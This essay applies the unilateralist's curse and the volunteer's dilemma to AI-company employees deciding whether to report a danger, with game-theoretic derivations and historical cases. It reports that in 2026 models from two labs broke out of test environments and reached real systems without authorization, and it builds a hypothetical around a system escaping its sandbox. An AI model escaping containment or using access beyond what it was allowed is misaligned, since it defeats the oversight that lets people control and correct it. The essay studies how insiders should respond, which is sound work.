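# The volunteer's dilemma and the unilateralist's curse: when AI insiders should raise an alarm

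## Two opposite ways a group of insiders can fail

The unilateralist's curse and the volunteer's dilemma are two models of groups in which any one member can act for everybody. In the curse, several well-meaning people can each take some step alone, and the step happens too often because the person who overrates it most decides for everyone. In the dilemma, an act would benefit everyone but burden whoever does it, so each person prefers that somebody else do it, and perhaps nobody does. A sociologist described the dilemma and a group of philosophers described the curse, nearly thirty years apart. Both models bear on when somebody inside an AI company who knows of a danger should raise an alarm.

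### Ten employees and one test result

Suppose ten employees of an AI company each see the same log from a test of an unreleased system. The log seems to show the system reaching a computer outside its test environment. That may be what happened, or the entry may come from a logging fault or a permission that an engineer left open by mistake. Each employee forms a view, and any of them could raise an alarm without asking the others.

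The case is invented, but it closely resembles recent events. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, according to Fortune (2026). In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies feared some unreleased models were too unsafe to release, and cited more than two dozen sources on the widening gap between what the systems can do and how well people can control them.

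Suppose instead that the log was faulty. Nine of the ten employees realize or suspect this and say nothing. The tenth is certain that the system escaped and tells a newspaper. By evening the company is answering questions about an escape that never happened, and the next employee with a real warning may find it harder to be believed.

Or suppose the system really did get out. All ten employees believe it did and think someone should report it. But whoever files the report will suffer for it, perhaps through an awkward few months with a manager, perhaps by losing their job. One employee assumes the security lead will file it. The security lead assumes whoever ran the test already has. The person who ran the test is hoping for a promotion and would much rather the security lead did it. Nobody files a report, and the company ships the system.

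Until the truth about the log comes out, the nine who were right to keep quiet look much like the ten who were wrong to, because both groups saw a log and said nothing.

### Where the two ideas come from

The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. When several bidders guess the worth of the same item, the highest bidder wins and is quite likely to have guessed too high. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extends the argument from bidders who want a bargain to people who want the common good. The name had appeared a little earlier in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012), a short mathematical addendum to the same work. Most people cite the journal article, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*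 (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016).

Nobody in their model is selfish or reckless. People's estimates of a step scatter around its true value, some too high and some too low, with no lean either way. If the group acted on its average estimate, the errors would mostly cancel. When any one person can act, only the highest estimate matters, and the more people there are, the further above the truth the highest estimate is likely to sit. A rough number helps here. Suppose each of the ten employees has one chance in ten of taking a harmless log for an emergency, and their errors are unrelated. One employee alone would raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time. Ten employees, each acting on their own judgment, would produce at least one false alarm about 65 percent of the time, though no individual has become any more careless. (The general formula also takes in how harmful the step is, since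 fewer people mistake a disaster for a good idea.)

Bostrom and colleagues give a real example, the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have brought them into the country. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, reportedly remarking that a few could do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Other landowners may have thought importing them was a bad idea, but that made no difference because Austin could act alone.

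The sociologist Diekmann (1985) set out the volunteer's dilemma, the older of the two problems, as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives an everyday example. A driver on a busy street passes a broken traffic signal, as do hundreds of other commuters, and wonders whether to phone the authorities. If someone else calls, the driver's own call is wasted effort, but if everyone reasons this way, the signal stays broken.

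If at least one person volunteers, everyone gets the benefit, but each volunteer also takes a loss. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets nothing. The loss is smaller than the benefit, a condition that Diekmann (1993) repeats in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, so a person who knew that nobody else would act would volunteer at once. People hold back because they don't know whether anyone else will act, and in the game's equilibrium each of them volunteers only some of the time.

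Diekmann connected the game with diffusion of responsibility, which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had described in 1968. People feel less obliged to act because others could act too. The game is slightly different because it involves a calculation about the burden of acting, which a person with a healthy sense of duty can also make. Bergstrom and colleagues call such people "last-resort types", who would do the job if nobody else were going to but would rather somebody else did. A group made up entirely of them can still leave the signal broken.

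| | Unilateralist's curse | Volunteer's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| What one act does | Commits everybody to a step that may be good or bad | Gives everybody a benefit |
| Who bears its cost | Everybody, if the step was a mistake | The person who acts |
| What people disagree about | Whether anyone should take the step | Nothing about its worth; each would like someone else to take it |
| Which error results | Somebody takes a harmful step | Nobody takes a needed step |
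| What more people do to the risk | Make a harmful step more likely | Make it more likely that nobody acts |
| The ten employees | A false alarm | Silence about a real danger |

The row about numbers holds for the basic versions of both models, but each has exceptions. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay on the game theory, considers people who know about the curse and allow for it. In its model, the chance of a harmful step no longer climbs towards certainty as the group grows, but settles at a lower level that can still be high. Because these people set a higher bar for acting, they also stay silent more often when they should speak. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025) assume that the burden on each volunteer falls steeply as others join in. If that burden is low enough to begin with, a larger group becomes more likely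 to get the job done. Whistleblowing is one of their examples, since a company finds it harder to retaliate against twenty people than against one.

### What "mirror image" means here

In both the volunteer's dilemma and the unilateralist's curse, one person's act is enough, and the result is the same whoever performs it. The curse leads to too much action and the dilemma to too little, and their causes differ. The curse comes from disagreement about whether a step is worth taking, so it would arise even among people who had nothing to lose by acting. The dilemma arises because whoever acts loses something that the others do not, and it would occur even in a group that agreed about everything else.

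The two failures have different causes, which can be removed one at a time. Suppose the ten employees all learn that they read the log in the same way. The curse disappears because there is no longer an outlier to act on a stray opinion, although all ten could still be wrong. The dilemma remains unless they also settle who will write the report. Suppose instead that the company somehow guarantees that nobody will lose anything by raising an alarm. This removes the dilemma but may well make the curse worse, because the fear of losing a job had been holding back the mistaken employee along with everybody else.

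This is also why the models give different answers about a danger that is real. Bostrom and colleagues argue that when a step is worth taking, somebody in the group will very likely take it even if one or two people are too cautious, so ten witnesses are safer than one. Diekmann's game gives the opposite result, because a lone witness would certainly have spoken. The answers differ only because the speaker loses something by speaking in Diekmann's game, and Bostrom and colleagues leave that loss out of their model.

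Real employees will often face both problems at once, because they disagree about the log and each would also suffer personally for speaking up. These pressures work against each other. The prospect of personal harm prevents some false alarms, while the spread of opinion leads to some true alarms that nobody would otherwise have raised. Bostrom and colleagues accept a similar point, writing that where other forces strongly discourage people from acting alone, the curse could bring the amount of solo action closer to the right level. Anyone advising a company's staff therefore needs to know which problem is larger, not just that one of them exists.

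### Two other opposites of the curse

Two further ideas can pass for the opposite of the curse, and it is easy to confuse either with the problem of waiting.

One is the spoiler case, in which a single person can block what all the others want. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld promised to release if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr was not released. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They treat such cases as the same curse "with merely the sign reversed", since the person with the lowest opinion of a plan decides for everyone. Armstrong (2016) concludes that people who can each start a project alone should lower their estimate of its benefit, and people who can each block one should raise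 it.

Suppose the AI company will release its system only if all ten employees sign. Nine sign, but the tenth overrates the danger and refuses, so a useful and safe product is not released. This differs from the volunteer's dilemma, although in both cases something good fails to happen. Here nine people did their part, and the tenth refused out of conviction. Adding an eleventh person with a veto would make this failure more likely, whereas adding one person willing to act would solve the volunteer's dilemma.

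An alarm can also be a veto. If a single report is enough to halt a launch, the employee who raises it both starts something, such as an investigation, and blocks the launch. The advice is the same under either description. The employee keenest on the alarm also thinks worst of the launch, so if they discount their case for the alarm, they must also think better of the launch. The volunteer's dilemma can't be redescribed as a spoiler case in this way, because nobody in it has misjudged the danger.

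The other idea is the unilateralist's gift, some writers' name for situations where people acting alone make others better off. Open-source software is the usual example. Anyone can publish a better program, and a worse one does little damage because users keep the program they have. People can take the best contributions and ignore the rest, whereas under the curse everyone has to live with the worst judgment in the group.

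Software that is given away can still be in short supply because good software takes time to write, so the volunteer's dilemma applies again. But the dilemma doesn't always keep people from contributing. Wikipedia and the Linux operating system both attracted thousands of unpaid contributors, which Bergstrom and colleagues attribute to people who would rather do the good deed themselves than see somebody else do it.

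Whether an alarm is closer to the curse or to the gift depends largely on how easily its recipients can discard a mistaken one. If all ten employees send private notes to a competent safety team, the team can throw out the mistaken notes in an afternoon, so there seems to be little reason to want fewer of them. If the same ten alarms became front-page stories, the mistaken ones would be much harder to undo.

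### Insiders and alarms

An insider here is anyone who knows of a danger through work in or for an AI company, including contractors and outside testers. People who have only read about the danger in the news don't count, however well they understand it. This matters because both problems depend on how many people could act, and the ten employees may have miscounted. If an outside firm ran the test, its staff have seen the log too, so more people might misread it, and each of the ten has more people they might expect to report it.

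An alarm is a report that something is dangerous, and it can go to managers, the board, a regulator or the public. For the two models, these options differ mainly in how much checking can still happen before the report takes effect. A manager can have someone recheck the log and find the fault. A manager can also ignore the report, which is why there needs to be a board or a regulator to turn to. A public alarm isn't checked in this way before it goes out, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Fortune reported that Jacob Coxon used social media to take his September 2026 warning, that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", directly to the public. Earlier that year, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described experts at AI companies who had quit in protest or gone public with their concerns.

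So the curse is strongest when an employee goes to the public, and weaker when the report goes to someone who can look into it and reject it. The volunteer's dilemma can arise at any stage. Suppose one of the ten tells a manager, the others hear of it, and a month later nothing has changed. Someone now ought to write to the board, but any of the ten could do it, so each may again wait for someone else to.

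## The case for restraint: the person who misjudges most decides for everyone

Suppose again that the log was faulty, and that telling a newspaper about it would do more harm than good. Let V be the true value of telling the newspaper, which here is negative. None of the ten employees knows V. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each person's estimate is V plus a random error, the errors are independent, and a person acts whenever their own estimate is above zero.

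For a harmful step to look worthwhile, somebody's error has to be bigger than −V, enough to lift a negative value past zero. Write F(x) for the chance that a single error is no bigger than x. One person then holds back with probability F(−V). All N people hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)^N

If V = −1 and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error in judging it, and F(1) is roughly 0.84. A lone employee then goes ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one employee goes ahead is about 50 percent with four employees, 58 percent with five, and 82 percent with ten.

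The size of the harm matters only relative to the size of people's errors in estimating it. At least one of five people will take a step whose value is −0.1 about 95 percent of the time, while at least one of ten will take a step whose value is −3 only about once in 75 times. But disasters are often hard to estimate, so a larger harm doesn't always make the step less likely. If the typical error is also three times larger, the step worth −3 is as likely to be taken as the step worth −1 was before, and at least one of the ten takes it 82 percent of the time.

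### Judging as if everyone else had said no

In an auction, a careful bidder guards against the winner's curse by bidding less than their best guess, which economists call bid shading. They should bid what the item would probably be worth if they had already won it, because winning means that everybody else guessed lower. Bostrom and colleagues recommend the same correction here. An employee who is about to call a newspaper should suppose that the other nine have all looked at the log and decided against calling, and then ask how good the idea still seems.

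If a colleague is going to call the newspaper anyway, the story comes out whatever this employee does. The employee's choice matters only if the other nine have declined, so the employee should plan for that case. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a recent essay for people who campaign on behalf of AI systems that might have moral standing, recommends the same test. It adds that whoever acts alone is more likely to be someone with worse judgment than the others, and will probably also carry out the step less well.

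How much extra caution this calls for depends partly on how many people could act. Bostrom and colleagues work through an example in which the values of possible steps follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, as do the errors in people's estimates of those values. Someone who is the only person able to act should do so on any estimate above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, each should wait for one above 1.0. About half of all possible steps would get an estimate above zero, and about a quarter would get one above 1.0, so a person with three colleagues who could also act should take about half as many steps as a person alone.

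The thresholds depend on the strong assumptions that everyone knows how the values and errors are distributed, how many people could act, and that the others are using the same threshold. They also assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful when ten employees read the same log. If one of them misread a misleading line, several probably did, so the group has fewer independent chances of error than its headcount suggests, and a threshold meant for ten people would be too high. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people usually can't do the full calculation.

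A footnote in their 2013 version describes a case in which each person sees only a red or a green light, and the light is right 75 percent of the time. Nobody can wait for a stronger signal, so the best policy for a large group is for each person to act on green only some of the time. If good and bad steps are equally common and matter equally, the best rate for ten people is about 22 percent. The group then takes 83 percent of the good steps, and it takes 43 percent of the harmful ones, down from 94 percent if everyone always acted on green. But an employee who decided at random whether to report an escaped AI system would have a hard time justifying that to the board.

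*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* draws on 1998 work by Feddersen and Pesendorfer to argue that when people share a goal, acting on their raw estimates is not an equilibrium, because each would do better to set a higher threshold for acting.

### The principle of conformity

Since few people will compute a threshold, Bostrom and colleagues propose a general rule, the principle of conformity. It applies to people acting for the common good when any one of them could start or spoil something alone. Under this rule, each should become less willing to do so, by just enough that the group can expect to take such steps neither too often nor too rarely.

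The rule therefore requires a certain amount of caution but does not forbid acting alone. A group whose members never acted when anyone might disagree would be far too cautious. People can comply by correcting their own estimates, as above, by discussing the matter, or by voting. They can also keep their own opinion and leave the decision to the group or to an established authority, an approach Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". An employee following it might write a blunt memo calling the release a mistake but not phone a newspaper.

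Better checking helps too. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives an example with ten organizations. If reviewers inside and outside each one cut its error rate from 10 percent to 3 percent, the chance that none of them wrongly goes ahead rises from 35 percent to about 74 percent. One of the ten employees might similarly ask an engineer from another team to reread the log before doing anything else.

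### Was horsepox a real case?

The best-known possible example of the curse in modern times is the synthesis of horsepox virus. Horsepox does not cause disease in people, but it is related to the virus that causes smallpox. KPBS (2018) reported that a pharmaceutical executive, Seth Lederman, wanted the virus because it might lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. A team under David Evans at the University of Alberta ordered gene fragments by mail, joined them into the full genome and produced a virus that could infect cells and reproduce. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), Evans first discussed the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018.

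Gregory Lewis (2018) suggests in *Horsepox synthesis* that synthesizing horsepox may be a case of the unilateralist's curse. He argues that if one scientist in a hundred pursues research that everyone ought to leave alone, the consequences could in theory be unconscionable, even if the other ninety-nine refrain.

The horsepox case fits the model only partly. Other teams could probably have done the same work, and Joshua Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) write in *It Only Takes One* that those teams "might have refrained" over biosecurity concerns. This is hard to confirm, because a laboratory that decides against an experiment rarely leaves a record of the decision. The model also assumes that everyone is aiming at the common good, but here a company hoped to sell a vaccine. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall point out in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*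 that a successful vaccine could qualify for a US incentive scheme offering priority review. Commercial interest might explain the decision without any misjudgment.

Experts also disagree about whether the step was harmful. Inglesby (2018) argues in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that publication made it technically easier to build smallpox and that the claimed benefits did not justify this. DiEuliis and colleagues thought such work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which would limit misuse by some kinds of people. The researchers themselves, Noyce and Evans (2018), accept in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that any method for assembling horsepox could also be used for smallpox, but argue that synthetic biology had already undermined the policy of keeping dangerous viruses locked away. If they are right, the experiment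 may have been a useful warning rather than an example of the curse.

The journals may be a cleaner example than the laboratory. Two rejected the paper, but a third accepted it, so the rejections didn't prevent publication. Even this example works only if the first two rejected the paper because of the danger, and editors sometimes reject papers for other reasons.

### From a virus to an alarm

An insider's public disclosure resembles that publication, since one person can decide on it for everyone. It can also be an information hazard, true information that can do harm when it spreads. People who were worried about the horsepox research helped to publicize it. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, describes how the methods led to press coverage that spelled out what they made possible.

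In a grimmer example from *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, by Gregory Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioterror program. They suggest that disclosures meant to raise the alarm may have to clear a higher bar when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. An AI insider is usually better placed than the virologists, though, because a warning can leave out the method. For example, an insider can tell the public that a system escaped its test environment without explaining how.

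Secrecy can also go wrong. The same paper describes a case from 2013 in which researchers believed they had found a new botulinum toxin with no antitoxin, so they withheld its genetic sequence. That severely restricted how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories did obtain the bacteria, their results contradicted the original findings about how different the toxin was and whether antitoxins worked against it. Withholding the sequence had made it harder to discover that the danger was overstated. Similarly, ten employees who keep a faulty log to themselves may never find out that it's faulty.

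### Will somebody always take a good step?

Bostrom and colleagues see "no problem for positive initiatives", and within their model they are right. If V is +1, a single person wrongly holds back 16 percent of the time, but the group misses a good step only if everyone holds back. With four people, that happens less than one time in a thousand.

The result depends on people losing nothing by raising the alarm. Suppose instead that whoever raises it expects a personal loss, and will act only if the public benefit looks large enough to make up for it. That expected loss raises the bar for acting just as deliberate caution does. The table applies the same formula to four people at three bars.

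| Estimate each of the four waits for | Harmful step (V = −1): somebody takes it | Good step (V = +1): nobody takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 50% | Under 0.1% |
| Above 1.0 | 9% | 6% |
| Above 2.0 | 0.5% | 50% |

At a bar of 2.0, the group misses good steps as often as it took harmful ones at a bar of zero. This assumes that none of the four people waits for another to act. If each instead hopes that a colleague will go first, as in the volunteer's dilemma, the group will miss more good steps.

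A shared bias has a similar effect. The model assumes that people's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, but employees who like their company and own shares in it may tend to think its product is safe. In another footnote to the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues say that when everyone is biased against an action, the curse may sometimes help by correcting for that bias. They think such situations may be rare, but a shared bias of this kind may be fairly common inside a company that is about to launch a product.

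### The trouble with Galileo

People who defied their peers often turned out to be right, an objection Bostrom and colleagues raise against their own argument. In the 2013 version of their paper, they admit that the principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they call "embarrassing for our argumentation". The 2016 version omits Galileo but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers.

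One of their replies is that people remember the successes. Most attempts to act alone may fail with minor consequences, while a few succeed spectacularly. Another is that the good outcomes may have been luck. A gambler can win on a foolish bet. A run of such wins would normally be suspicious, but these bets were connected. Everyone who defied authority in the name of science was in effect betting that science would be good for humanity, and that bet paid off.

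Their third reply, that the curse offset other pressures against acting alone, complicates the case for the principle, as they acknowledge in the 2013 version. If history merely turned out well by luck, people should adopt the principle now. But if a pull toward conformity still offsets the curse, removing only the curse could make matters worse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this pull has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for originality.

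Companies rarely reward employees for embarrassing them. The table shows how fear of being fired might affect four employees. Suppose this fear has already raised their threshold for raising an alarm to 1.0, which happens to be where the model would set it. If they then learn about the curse and add another 1.0 to be safe, they will stay silent about half of the real dangers worth +1, in exchange for preventing a few more false alarms. Employees should therefore ask how cautious they already are before deciding how much caution to add.

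Defenders of acting alone can point out that many things still discourage it: the wish to fit in, loyalty to friends, lawsuits, lost funding, and the difficulty of thinking of anything better than what everyone already does. They can also cite heroes such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. But history seems to me a poor test of the principle in either direction, since the famous cases mix honest disagreement with oppression and conflicting interests. The model applies to people who share a goal and differ over how to reach it, and Tubman and the slaveholders did not share one. Stanislav Petrov, who is also often cited, doesn't support the case for more alarms. He was the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false, and his achievement was not to pass it on as real.

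Joseph Rotblat is a better example. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium might cause a chain reaction and a huge explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war came, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he told colleagues, and this started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether telling them was a mistake.

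The 2013 version contains another objection that the later one omits. A rule that helps a group act together also helps a bad group. If each member of a criminal cartel could destroy it by walking out, everyone else is better off when the members don't defer to one another. Employees of a company that is hiding a danger are in a similar but milder position, and outsiders have reason to hope that some of them don't conform.

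### Where institutions already do the work

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that it often doesn't matter in practice, because institutions already catch the mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, however many rivals have looked at it, because later trials exist to find such problems. Markets similarly depend on entrepreneurs trying ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most of those ideas are. *Against Multilateralism* (2019) gives the everyday example of the Scandinavian right to roam, which lets anyone cross another person's land without asking, provided they don't disturb the natural environment. Permission is unnecessary because this condition limits the damage they can do.

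Armstrong thinks the curse deserves attention where such protections are missing: rare but extreme disasters, weakly regulated activities, and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three categories. Rare disasters also leave little data, so people's estimates of them vary widely, which makes the curse worse.

Within a company, a competent safety team serves the same purpose as the drug trials, and a warning to the press bypasses it. But Armstrong's three conditions fit the launch of a powerful AI system at least as well as a warning about it. He says that a large technology company shouldn't rely on its first judgment of an innovation that regulators will struggle to undo.

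### When the company is the one acting alone

Some recent work treats the company as the party acting alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers in a winner-take-all race to build artificial general intelligence. If each believes its own safety work is better than its rival's, then the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the sooner it will want to launch. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, which is a loose use of the term because the problem comes from rivalry as well as mistaken estimates. Still, overrating one's own safety work is the kind of error the original model is about.

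*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) examines how a firm's approval rules change its appetite for risk. When any one member can approve a project, the group gives more weight to gains and less to losses than its members do. When everybody has to agree, the reverse happens. A company that lets any executive approve a launch may therefore take more risk than the people who work there would.

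In November 2026 a related dispute broke out over a plan called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". The plan says that people at a leading AI company who believe the company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit at once and explain their concerns to the media and governments. The essayist Scott Alexander opposes it. According to *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he would instead have the more responsible companies build dangerous systems as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use the lead to work on safety, and release at the last moment before less careful rivals overtake them. *Contra Scott on SURA* objects that this is functionally the same as racing.

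The argument for restraint applies fully to SURA's public warning, which any one employee can give on everyone's behalf, but hardly applies to the resignation, which doesn't commit anyone else. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a milder step, in which one company stops its research into more capable systems and resumes if the others don't follow. A mistaken pause wastes time and money, but the company can end it. Alexander's alternative relies much more on people's judgment, because it depends on companies being right when they think they're careful. An employee who keeps quiet out of respect for the principle of conformity may be leaving the decision to whichever company is most confident in itself.

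## The case for speaking up: everyone waits for someone else

Now suppose the log was accurate. The system did get out, all ten employees know it, and all ten think somebody should tell the board. In Diekmann's game, each of them gains U if anyone speaks, and each person who speaks bears a smaller private loss, K.

U is what one employee thinks they gain, which may be far less than the benefit to the world. A warning could save a thousand strangers and still have a modest U for an employee who rarely thinks about strangers. The cost of speaking up can then be most of U, even if it looks trivial next to a thousand lives.

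### How often nobody speaks

An employee who speaks gets U − K for certain. An employee who keeps quiet gets U if any of the other N − 1 people speaks, and nothing otherwise. If each person keeps quiet with probability q, independently of the rest, then all the others are silent with probability q^(N−1), and keeping quiet is worth

U(1 − q^(N−1))

If speaking were worth more than this, everyone would speak, and then each would do better to leave it to the others. If it were worth less, nobody would speak, and then each would do better to speak. When everyone behaves alike, the only equilibrium (a pattern that nobody gains by departing from alone) is the one where the two choices are worth the same:

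U − K = U(1 − q^(N−1))

Subtracting U from both sides and dividing by −U leaves q^(N−1) = K/U. So each person stays silent with probability

q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1))

and all N of them stay silent with probability

q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))

Suppose K is a fifth of U. With two people, each keeps quiet 20 percent of the time, and both do so 4 percent of the time. With ten, each keeps quiet 84 percent of the time, and nobody speaks 17 percent of the time. Adding more people raises the chance that nobody speaks toward 20 percent, but never past it.

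The middle step of the derivation implies that the chance that all the others stay silent is K/U, however many others there are. When an eleventh employee joins, everybody becomes less likely to speak up, by just enough to offset the extra person who might. Each person's chance of being decisive is therefore 20 percent, whether they have one colleague or a thousand. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2023) uses this result for a wider family of games.

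| K/U | Nobody speaks, two people | Nobody speaks, ten people | Limit for very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 46% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 78% | 80% |

How much employees would lose by reporting a danger, relative to what they would gain, matters much more here than how many of them there are. If the loss is a hundredth of the gain, someone will nearly always report the danger, even in a large group. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) argues that a group can benefit from deliberately running a risk, because making inaction more damaging raises the chance that somebody acts, though few people would recommend this for an escaped AI system.

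The group wastes effort as well as missing alarms. When K/U is 0.2, an average of about 1.6 people speak in a group of any size, but nobody has arranged who will speak, so sometimes three people do and each loses K, and sometimes nobody does. *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) describes both kinds of waste. Together they leave each person with an average of U − K, or 0.8U, the same as if that person had simply spoken. If the ten had drawn lots to choose one speaker, each could have expected 0.98U.

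Real people don't follow the formula closely. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) reports that experiments support the prediction that each person volunteers less in a larger group, but typically not the prediction that the group fails more often.

### How long the waiting lasts

In the basic game, everyone chooses once, but an employee who says nothing on Monday can still speak on Thursday. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, modelled the problem as one of waiting, and the sociologist Jeroen Weesie did the same for bystanders in 1993. Each person decides how long to hold out, everyone suffers in the meantime, and the first to give in bears the burden of acting. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Shapira and Eshel, in *On the Volunteer Dilemma I*, borrow Richard Dawkins's example of emperor penguins standing at the edge of the ice,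 each hoping that another will dive first and show whether there is a seal in the water.

Let speaking cost c, once, and let each week of unaddressed danger cost each person d. Suppose everybody is equally likely to speak at any moment, at a rate of λ per week, so that in a short stretch of time h each person speaks with probability λh. An employee can speak now and pay c. Or the employee can hold out for h and then speak if nobody else has. Holding out costs an extra dh. It also gives the other N − 1 people a chance of (N − 1)λh to speak first, which would save the employee c. The employee is indifferent when the loss equals the expected saving:

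dh = (N − 1)λh × c, so λ = d/((N − 1)c)

With N people each speaking at that rate, the first alarm arrives at a rate of Nλ, and the average wait is one divided by that rate:

(N − 1)c/(Nd)

If speaking up is as bad for each person as ten weeks of danger, c/d is 10 weeks. A person alone speaks up at once. Two people wait 5 weeks on average, ten people wait 9, and no group waits more than 10 on average. Ten people would still be silent after 20 weeks about 11 percent of the time. After nine weeks of silence, the ten face the same choice they faced on the first day, so the expected wait is another nine weeks.

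The waiting wipes out everything the group could have gained from needing only one person to speak. Each of the ten suffers nine weeks of danger on average and has a one-in-ten chance of speaking and bearing c, which adds the equivalent of another week. Each person's expected loss is therefore ten weeks, the same as if they had spoken on the first day.

The derivation assumes that all the witnesses learn of the danger together, have the same c and d, know this about one another, and don't discuss who should go first. One alarm ends the danger immediately, and only the first speaker suffers for speaking. The danger does the same damage every week, and it is never too late for a warning to help. The derivation also assumes that the witnesses see at once when somebody speaks, which is doubtful in a company with a confidential reporting channel. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing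 in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, points out that people who can't observe one another are in effect choosing simultaneously, and each will volunteer immediately or not at all. An employee who waits to see whether a colleague has filed a confidential report may never find out.

The assumption of steady weekly harm also fits some dangers badly, because an AI system might do no harm for months and then a great deal in an afternoon. Shapira and Eshel analyze a threat that could kill the whole group at any moment until one member ends it by taking a separate risk D of dying. If the threat strikes at a constant rate s, each of n members volunteers at the rate s(1 − D)/((n − 1)D). The probability that disaster strikes before anyone volunteers is then (n − 1)D/(n − D). If D is 20 percent, this probability is zero with one person, 11 percent with two and 18 percent with ten. It doesn't depend on s, because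 doubling the rate of the threat also doubles the rate at which people volunteer.

### When everyone knows who will act

Besides the equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike, the game has N others, and in each of them one particular person speaks while the rest keep quiet. If the security lead is sure to speak, nobody else gains by speaking, and if nobody else will speak, the security lead does best to speak. The same is true of anyone else in the group, including the newest intern. In each of these equilibria the alarm is always raised and only one person bears K. But ten people who haven't talked to each other can't tell which of the ten equilibria they are in.

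When helping is harder or riskier for some bystanders than for others, it can be clear who should act. Diekmann imagines three bystanders watching somebody drown, and only one of the three can swim. Everybody knows the swimmer should jump in, which fits the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that people coordinate on whatever answer stands out.

When two people face different costs, the indifference argument perversely implies that the one with the higher cost is more likely to speak. Each has to stay silent just often enough to keep the other indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so each one's probability of silence equals the other's ratio of cost to benefit. If the benefit is 100 and the costs are 10 and 50, the person with the lower cost stays silent half the time, and the other only a tenth of the time. Diekmann tried these numbers on students in Mannheim, who did roughly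 the opposite.

In a waiting game, a deadline can single out the same person, as Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) show in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*. Suppose the AI company will ship its system in 30 weeks, after which a warning is useless. Nine of the employees would find speaking up as bad as ten weeks of danger, but the security lead would find it only as bad as six.

1. After week 20, none of the nine will speak, because there are fewer than ten weeks of danger left to prevent. The lead would still be willing to speak until week 24.
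2. So if week 20 arrives in silence, the lead knows that nobody else is going to act, and speaks.
3. Shortly before week 20, the other nine would therefore rather wait for the lead than pay. The lead can work this out, and gains nothing by holding out until week 20.
4. The same reasoning applies to the weeks before that, and so on back to the first day, when the lead speaks and nobody has waited at all.

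Other things being equal, the volunteer in their model is whoever has the highest ratio of benefit to cost, is most impatient, or will enjoy the benefit longest. They suggest that professors close to retirement are therefore less likely than younger colleagues to agree to chair a department. The argument requires everybody to know everybody else's costs and to reason backward through the whole period, which people sharing a dirty bathroom may not be able to do.

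People also often don't know how much their colleagues would lose by speaking up. An employee who has quietly accepted a job elsewhere may have less to lose than anyone else, but the others don't know that. In Bliss and Nalebuff's version of the game, people wait longer the more they would lose by acting, so the person with the least to lose volunteers, but only after a delay.

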